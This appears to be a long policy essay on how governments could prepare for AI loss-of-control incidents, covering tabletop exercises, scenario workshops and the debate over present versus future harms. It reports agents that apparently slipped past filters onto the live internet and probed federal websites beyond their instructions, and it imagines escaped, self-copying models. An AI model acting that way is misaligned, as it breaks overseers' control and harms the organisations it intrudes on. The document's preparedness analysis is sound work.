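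In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". This is probably too pessimistic, because a government that could detect an escaped model but not contain it could still warn hospitals and banks to disconnect.

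They also found no UK body in charge of working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments, although the Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment. The laws of the EU, California and New York require companies to report incidents, on the assumption that whoever receives the report can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap first steps: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and checking which people at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. Governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.

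### A model reaches the internet

Suppose a developer tells the US government that a model in training has gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company has stopped the training run but cannot yet rule out that the model copied itself elsewhere.

The first half of this has already happened. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run and later paused other training of its most capable models.

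The method turns the story into a list of tasks, and then asks who could perform each one in late 2026.

| Task | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the government | The developer | A national contact and a deadline in hours |
| Take charge | The White House, a cyber agency or the Commerce Department | An agreement on which of them leads |
| Verify the report | Government testers and outside evaluators, if the developer cooperates | A right to see the records immediately |
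| Stop the model on the developer's computers | The developer | A clear government power to order it and check |
| Stop copies elsewhere | Cloud companies and network operators | Prepared contacts and legal orders |
| Warn possible victims | Cyber agencies | Rules on what they may disclose |

The state reporting deadlines, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, are far too long for a model that may be copying itself. A company could also argue that it doesn't have to report brief internet access that caused no known harm. Reports would go to a state, which would then have to alert the federal government.

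Verification would be difficult too. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes separate incidents, disclosed by OpenAI that September, in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI warned the agencies involved. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found "no evidence of any impact". OpenAI, Transluce and the department each had only part of the evidence, and neither Transluce nor the department is responsible for judging whether OpenAI still controls its models.

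The company can act fastest because it can stop its own training runs, as OpenAI did in September. The government's legal position is much less clear. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June, are a poor basis for ordering a company to switch off its own computers. Government lawyers might find a general emergency power that applies, but they would be arguing about it during the emergency. A president would also have to want to use it. Condon quotes Donald Trump as saying after the September incidents that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

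For each stage of a crisis, Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a capability is needed yet, whether a well-meaning government would know to use it, and whether it could reach its target. Verification meets all three conditions on the first evening. Shutting down rented cloud computers meets them only once somebody finds a copy of the model there. By then the model could be spreading too fast for officials to look up whom to call, so they need to have contacts and draft orders ready, even though they may never use them.

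Officials would also have to decide whether an incident was an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system acquires substantial resources before anyone notices.

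*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If an escaped model were running in two known data centres, officials could shut both down and accept the disruption. If it had spread to thousands of unknown machines, it would matter more whether water companies and hospitals could keep working without their usual networks. That resilience takes years to build, but it also protects against ordinary hackers.

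The case for building government capacity doesn't depend on AGI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that damaging AI incidents may become permanent, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it limits the damage. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together security experts and Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu to look for "no regrets" measures. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems become more capable and autonomous, whether or not anyone can tell when AGI arrives.

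### RAND's exercises

The think tank RAND has rehearsed crises like this with officials, researchers and business leaders. Girven, who works on its "Day After AGI" exercises, reports that RAND held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players per session. The programme's web page, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, now reports hundreds of simulations.

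In a typical session, the players act as the president's most senior security officials in a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of a crisis and some possible responses. The players recommend a course of action, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Note-takers record what the players wanted to know and what they wished they had.

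*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario closest to the example above. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. The 50 players included 17 current or former government officials, but 11 of them were in the same session. Another session had one official and 11 analysts.

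The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a way to identify the attacker quickly. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

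The players got stuck when they tried to switch off robots and control systems, because they didn't know which were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only those, or which companies to call. In the second half they wanted to attack the rogue AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, but nobody had a plan for either. Players in two sessions also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

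*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support. Players who mostly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Both groups needed to know whether the company's claim was true but had no quick way to find out.

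*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 people considered a virus designed with AI. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which health officials would also want for a natural pandemic. This fits Mengesha and colleagues' finding that governments are poorly prepared for biological threats and even less prepared for loss of control.

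European officials ran into similar problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, and acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product.

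### The Ottawa workshop

A one-day meeting in Canada took a broader approach. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five futures for 2030. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the futures and some possible responses.

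| Future in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Several controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
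| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone building it |

The main finding was that governments must prepare for all of these possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The workshop also made some bold recommendations, such as preventing anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process had judged the global risk tolerable. The final report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's view, so it shouldn't be treated as the Canadian government's position.

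The table is useful because it includes scenarios in which developers keep control of their AI. A plan only for escaped models would not address a president, general or chief executive who used an obedient model to seize power. The workshop therefore recommended checks inside companies as well as within and between countries. But three of the five responses depend on rivals cooperating, and agreeing that they should cooperate is easier than saying what officials should do when rivals refuse.

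### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are a good way to find practical gaps. For example, officials may discover that they cannot name the person who would carry out their plan. Exercises also introduce people who might have to work together later, and a two-hour session is short enough for a minister to attend.

Exercises provide no evidence about how likely a crisis is. Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". They also cannot show that a measure would work against a real AI, because the organisers decide how the fictional one behaves. When Smith and colleagues' players asked for a counterattack, the exercise could not show whether an electromagnetic pulse would stop the agents or only black out a city.

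The exercise format also encourages requests for more tools. People who spend two hours in a simulated disaster without the right tools will almost certainly ask for them, and they don't have to pay for them. RAND's funders include several philanthropists concerned about extreme risks from AI, although RAND says that donors don't influence its findings. The European sessions also used RAND's method, so their similar results are only partly independent.

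Exercises would be more informative if they compared groups playing under different conditions. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure. If organisers gave one of these advantages to a random half of the groups, and those groups reached better decisions sooner, officials would have a reason to buy it. Officials could also run unannounced drills with real duty officers and company staff, and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

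### Preparations that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate the effect on governments, they imagine history since 1925 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". Many procedures don't speed up at all. American drug regulators, for example, must give 15 days' notice of certain meetings, which may have delayed a Covid-19 vaccine.

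Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how fast AI itself might improve once it does all the research on its successors. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their estimate depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling in the quality of AI software comes sooner than the one before, whereas if it is below 1, progress slows down. With average estimates from three fields of AI research, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take

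4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This is only a possibility, because in two of the three fields the plausible values of r extend below 1, and the calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. But if the calculation is roughly right, an agency that takes eight months to fill a post would find that the conditions it was hiring for had changed by the time the new employee started.

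MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that governments should leave some problems until better AI can give them better advice. There is little point, for example, in spending years searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But they give several reasons why other preparations can't wait.

Some dangers will arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, a group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Negotiating a treaty, winning an election or learning a new subject also takes people a long time, however good the advice is. Early rules can set precedents that last for decades.

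Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Once one side has won, it has little reason to make that promise. Before then, a guaranteed 20% of an enormous gain is worth more to most countries than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first fifth would meet their most urgent needs. This argument is weaker if a leader already feels sure of winning, and Condon quotes Trump as saying that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot".

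The same reasoning applies to the escaped model. Officials could reasonably wait for better AI to help write some of the software for analysing its behaviour. But they need to choose a lead agency, secure legal powers and hire staff before an emergency, because even a brilliant AI adviser couldn't get a law through Congress overnight.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to pay experts in AI policy, computer hardware and information security more, and to stop rejecting skilled applicants for lacking formal qualifications. Governments are unlikely to match the companies' salaries, but even a small permanent team would help. Some of RAND's players suggested borrowing experts from AI companies. This could work if the government signed agreements with several companies beforehand, so it wouldn't have to rely on the one whose model had escaped.

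They also point out that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best AI models in early 2025. This has changed in at least one department, the Pentagon, whose AI platform now has many users. But using AI to draft memos is very different from knowing when to trust it in a crisis, which takes practice. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments learn to use AI safely in policymaking, write emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, and hold war games about them.

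### Faster governments and checks on power

A government that uses AI to act faster may also become harder to restrain. Leaders currently need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. Courts and legislatures could also fall behind if only the executive had the best AI systems. A badly designed emergency power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

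This objection is serious because the speed that helps an honest government contain a model would also help a dishonest one act before anyone could stop it. But a slow government isn't necessarily safe either, because officials who can't control an emergency by lawful means may be tempted to improvise unlawful ones.

Chan and colleagues propose several safeguards. Governments could publish key information about the AI systems they use, require those systems to follow the law, and buy AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. Citizens and civil society groups could get timely access to AI that can detect and challenge unlawful government conduct. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that developers should decide beforehand what a model does if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional.

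Giving courts and legislatures their own tools looks like the most dependable of these options, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the executive's AI. A rule that AI must follow the law is harder to rely on, because developers can't yet guarantee that a model will obey any rule and lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. Publishing a model's instructions would let outsiders object to them, but wouldn't prove that the model follows them.

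Governments can also limit what they ask AI to do. In the internet-access emergency, officials could let an AI search millions of log entries for signs that the model had copied itself, because people could check what it found. Letting the AI decide which data centres to shut down might save an hour, but it would also mean that no official could refuse if a later president ordered a newspaper's computers shut down.

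## Whether tackling present harms is the better preparation

Emergency plans for an escaped model compete for money and staff with work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, fraud and faked intimate images. Many experts think governments should deal with those harms first, and some add that this is the best way to prepare for more powerful AI. American officials stated this view most clearly in October 2016.

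The National Science and Technology Council advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It believed the right near- and medium-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way for governments to build the capacity to handle speculative dangers was to attack "the less extreme risks already seen today", such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while funding some longer-term research.

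This was sensible advice for people who thought they had plenty of time. The letter introducing the council's report called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years, or before 2036. A government with 20 years' warning can leave most AGI-specific work to its successors. But in late 2026 even Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take a long time, thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI will beat any human expert before 2029.

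The officials had also asked researchers what would show that General AI was getting close. Some expected single systems to take on broader and less structured tasks, and the council's example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others expected one method to replace several separate ones. The most commonly cited technical challenge was transfer learning, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish might use what it had learned to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models have since replaced several separate methods and achieved this kind of transfer, but nobody has built a robot that can do all routine housecleaning as well as a person.

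The council wanted officials to track such milestones, report on them to senior leaders and have companies say when one was near. A government that followed all this advice would therefore have reconsidered the part about superintelligence several years ago.

The claim about capacity doesn't depend on a date, but it looks too optimistic. Before ChatGPT, regulators spent years applying existing rules to software that makes predictions about people, for example in hiring, lending, housing and public benefits. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) argues that regulators will need new tools to enforce the law on generative AI, which produces text and images. An auditor can compare a lending program's approval rates for men and women, but a chatbot used for thousands of purposes has no single set of decisions to compare. If experience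 with one kind of AI transfers only partly to the next, it will probably transfer even less well to a model that hides its behaviour from testers.

Some of the work on present harms would still be useful preparation for artificial general intelligence. A regulator that has forced a bank to hand over its records knows how to write a demand that holds up in court, and it could write one for a frontier AI developer.

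### Are the right policies really the same?

The earlier rule for when to prepare can make the council's other claim precise. With B for a measure's benefits without AGI and C for its cost, the break-even probability of AGI is

p = (C − B) ÷ (L × r)

where L × r is the loss that the measure would avert. The council was in effect claiming that nearly every policy worth having in 2016 was a no-regret measure, with B greater than C.

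Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan for loss of control costs $100 million, saves $40 million by improving the response to ordinary cyberattacks, and would avert $6 billion of damage if AGI arrived. The plan would have a net cost of $60 million if AGI didn't arrive, so it isn't a no-regret measure. But it breaks even at a 1% probability of AGI ($60 million ÷ $6 billion), and an official would have to be more than 99% confident that AGI was far away to reject it.

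The table applies this test to nine measures. The verdicts are judgements, since nobody has good figures for most of the costs.

| Measure | Value without AGI | What changes if AGI is near | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals faults in products people use | Reports must cover unreleased models and arrive within hours | No-regret, but needs a wider scope |
| Independent testing | Catches faults and misuse | Testers need access during development | No-regret, but needs to start earlier |
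| Liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | No company could pay for a catastrophe | No-regret, but weak preparation |
| Cybersecurity | Keeps out criminals and spies | The same defences slow an escaped model | No-regret |
| Anti-discrimination rules | Protect job applicants, tenants and borrowers | Very little | No-regret, but hardly preparation |
| Protection of models from theft | Protects trade secrets | A stolen model could give an enemy dangerous abilities | Basic security is no-regret; defence against foreign intelligence services depends on AGI being near |
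| Monitoring of automated AI research | Improves economic statistics a little | Gives early warning of a sudden jump in abilities | Depends on AGI being near |
| Plans for loss of control | Contacts and drills help in cyberattacks | Officials need them immediately | Mostly depends on AGI being near |
| International agreements | Shared tests and warnings help now | Limits on development may become worth their cost | Warnings are no-regret; limits depend on AGI being near |

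The council was right about more than half of these. A government should want the first five whether it expects AGI in 2028 or 2080, though it would design some of them differently depending on the date. If a hospital's software gives worse advice to women, the hospital can report it, and a two-week deadline is probably soon enough. That rule would be useless for an escaped model, which only the developer may know about. A government that designed its incident law around the hospital case could wrongly believe it had also prepared for an escaped model.

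Anti-discrimination rules are different. Discrimination is wrong and does real damage, which is reason enough to have them, but a government could enforce them perfectly and be no better at stopping an uncontrolled model. The 2016 argument conflates whether a measure is worth adopting with whether it prepares a government for AGI.

The measures that depend on AGI vary widely in cost. A few well-placed officials could monitor automated research, whereas an international limit on AI development might cost the economy billions. The limit therefore probably has a much higher break-even probability.

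In 2016, a plan for loss of control would have had almost no immediate use. B is larger now because in 2026 models from several companies broke into real organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Loss of control, at least in a mild form, is now one of the "risks already seen today", so under the council's own principle, officials should work on it.

### The case for starting with present harms

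In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The four researchers, known for a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", said the letter ignored harms that were already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the rapid spread of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice and degrades public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

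The researchers wanted regulation that enforces transparency and makes companies responsible for what their products do. Companies would have to make clear when media is synthetic, and disclose their training data and model designs. The researchers also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

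They are especially persuasive on responsibility, arguing that talk of powerful digital minds directs attention to the machine and away from the company that built it. The phrase "rogue AI" does this in accounts of the 2026 break-ins. People designed and ran the tests that went wrong, and the law can require them to be more careful whether or not a model has anything like a mind.

Gebru and colleagues also dismissed the dangers of more capable AI as "hypothetical" and warned against language that inflates what the systems can do. These claims have held up much less well, because a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis has considerable abilities, however one describes them. Their argument for accountability doesn't depend on dismissing the dangers, and is arguably stronger if it takes them seriously, because a company's duty of care should grow with the power of what it builds.

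Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed alternative, which they call resilience. It means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation fails badly if someone steals or copies a model, whereas resilience relies on many separate defences that are unlikely to fail together. For instance, a terrorist who gets biological advice from a chatbot still needs materials and equipment, so controlling those would help against terrorists with or without AI.

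Their 2026 essay, which the Berkman Klein Center introduced, uses the history of computer security as evidence. For years anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Governments didn't ban these tools, and defenders came to rely on them because defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The American government did restrict encryption software, which online banking and shopping later depended on.

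Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions can be painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also concede that their best-known argument, that society adopts AI slowly, doesn't apply to attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. They still doubt that restrictions would gain much time, since openly available models are only months behind the best. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with relatively little computing power supports this doubt, because powerful AI is harder to confine when training it takes less computing power.

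A third argument is that governments can prepare without forecasting. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, write mainly for developers, whom they urge to plan, imagine possible harms, act on what they find and then evaluate the process. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot for American veterans waiting to see a mental health counsellor. A narrow review might check only whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. A wider review that included veterans and social scientists might reveal that officials could cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut the number of human counsellors, and the reviewers could get a commitment against such cuts before the launch.

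Forecast accuracy would be a poor measure of success in this example, because if the commitment holds, the cuts never happen and the prediction turns out wrong even though the process worked. Katzman and colleagues would have regulators judge whether a developer looked for harms properly and acted on them, and hold it liable if it did not. They acknowledge that nobody has yet settled what counts as a proper search, and that companies may treat the exercise as a formality.

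### Replies to that case

This last method isn't limited to present harms. An official could use the same four steps to ask what happens if a developer loses control of a model, without predicting when that might happen. The argument is therefore at least as good a reason for the scenario planning and capability lists recommended by researchers focused on AGI as it is for concentrating on today's products.

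Measures that build resilience against present harms are less clearly useful as preparation for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience proposals into four groups. They call the measures in the first three "no regret", and these range from early warning systems to protecting a free press. The fourth group includes releasing models openly, encouraging competition between developers and having several regulators instead of one. They say the measures in this group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue them, but cautiously and ready to change course.

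This directly contradicts the council's claim that the policies are almost the same, and it comes from leading advocates of treating AI as normal. They also think a simple compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work. A government can't both protect a model from theft and encourage its developer to publish it for anyone to download.

Open release is also hard to reverse, which weakens the promise to change course. A company can release a withheld model later, but it can't recall one that millions of people have copied. For the most capable models, this is a good reason to wait. The wait may last only months if rivals catch up, so it does little good unless someone uses that time to fix the software of hospitals and power grids, as Narayanan and Kapoor want.

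Officials also have to decide how likely a disaster must be before they think about it. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. People buy fire insurance although most houses never burn down. This principle supports studying the danger and making cheap plans, but it doesn't justify every measure regardless of cost, because an expensive safeguard against one unlikely disaster uses up money needed to guard against others.

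Even official bodies that want present harms to come first tend to leave room for catastrophic risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. But the committee accepted that it could not rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Someone who accepts both points should want at least the indicators. The same article objects that wealthy countries can overlook people who are already suffering when they talk about extinction, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models.

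Timing is the hardest problem for a strict policy of addressing present harms first. *Radical Optionality* points out that institutions take years to build. A government that waits until it has dealt with present harms will never start preparing for future ones, because there will always be more present harms to address. Neither Gebru and colleagues nor Narayanan and Kapoor propose a date or condition for turning to future harms.

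### Proposals to join the two agendas

Several researchers think the dispute rests on a false choice. Six days before the date on the council's report, Baum (2016) responded to the complaint that superintelligence is "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and argued that some actions would serve both concerns. Baum (2018) later called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a more useful division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could then be allies against anyone who builds powerful systems without caring about the results.

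Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) also called the divide a mistake. Their article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argues that each side would itself benefit from listening to the other. People worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and working relationships because these could strongly affect what happens later. People worried about privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The partnership with the testing institutes supports the first point, because governments set up the institutes to test models that now look weak and have since used them to test much stronger ones.

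Present harms can also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may magnify other dangers to humanity, even if nobody ever builds AGI. For example, a government would struggle to warn the public about an escaped AI model if people had learned to suspect that any official video might be fake. Even someone who cared only about human extinction would then have a reason to support rules on synthetic media. The paper does not estimate how large such effects are, and its authors call it a first step.

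Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. They find that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** Does the problem come from today's systems or from much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** Do the effects come soon or last far into the future?
- **Certainty:** Do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
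- **Extremity:** Does the work cover harms of every size, or concentrate on the very largest?

A biased welfare program uses current technology, but if it pushes families into poverty, the effects could last for generations. Labeling the problem "near-term", as is usual, would discourage people from studying those later effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Bostrom's case didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The two actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

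The break-ins of 2026 have blurred the old division. On three of the same four questions they count as near-term harms, like biased loan decisions, because they involved current systems, they had immediate victims, and nobody doubts that they happened. They belong with the older worries about AGI only on the question of extremity, because some experts see them as small examples of something that could become very large.

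Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a particular policy despite disagreeing about the fundamental reasons for it. A trade unionist might want companies to report AI incidents to protect workers, while someone worried about extinction might want the same reports as a warning of loss of control. They can support the same bill without settling which of them is right.

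They suggest four areas where this could work: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international rules on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and limits on systems that covertly shape people's choices. Limits on covert influence would protect consumers from manipulation now, and could also prevent one generation of rulers from imposing its values permanently. Policies that don't depend on a particular forecast should stay useful for longer.

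American politics has since produced a rough example. The House Democrats who demanded hearings in August 2026 raised both the break-ins and mass unemployment in one letter, so members could sign it for either reason.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that avoids the underlying dispute can collapse when circumstances change, and that nobody knows beforehand where it will break. Open models are an obvious candidate, since a coalition formed around transparency could easily split over whether a developer should publish its model. They also acknowledge that a hasty deal may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to something better.

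They think the worst outcome is agreement on a principle so vague that it requires nothing, such as that developers should act responsibly, so they recommend tying every agreement to a specific policy. By that standard, the "joint guardrails" that President Trump said he had agreed with China are a poor model, while a channel for reporting named types of incident would be a good one. Joint agendas work best for the no-regret measures in the table. They help much less with monitoring automated research or limiting AI development, because someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to support either.

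### Does attention to AGI crowd out present harms?

Critics of the AGI debate often argue that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, which is a stronger claim than that present harms matter more. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued in 2023 that such talk shifts both resources and "legislative attention". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also warned that year against letting futuristic speculation crowd out nearer challenges. The argument can be useful to a company because it gives a reason to oppose rules aimed at its most powerful future models.

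*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the claim as a causal chain. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts from present harms. Both links are doubtful. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and an AI boom could easily draw more attention to the technology's faults. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could well distract officials, but this is a claim about lobbying and would need its own evidence.

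Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

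Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The table compares those who read about catastrophe with the control group. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of comparisons, which would otherwise produce some striking results by chance. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
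|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
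| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about catastrophe crowded out concern about present harms, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one of the six is. That figure, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves some weight, but the fall did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, the headlines about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about what AI could do now. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

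This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim. But participants saw only a handful of headlines, which can't reproduce years of news coverage. They also rated the risks separately, so they could mark them all as serious without having to prioritize. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is fair advice for a debate, but setting a budget often requires choosing between risks.

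A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw four short messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most age and political groups.

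The survey measures relative appeal, so it can't show that a warning about extinction moves nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and were looking for messages that work, so they had little reason to favour a theme. But each theme had only three messages, so clumsy wording could affect its score. One odd line about a chatbot therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. The survey also predates the break-ins and insiders' warnings of 2026, and those events may have made loss of control feel less remote.

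Their most interesting finding is the opposite of crowding out. American searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Anger about a present harm may therefore create the demand for regulation that people worried about AGI have failed to create. But the resulting law might not help with AGI, because a rule about how chatbots talk to children could pass easily without addressing models that escape.

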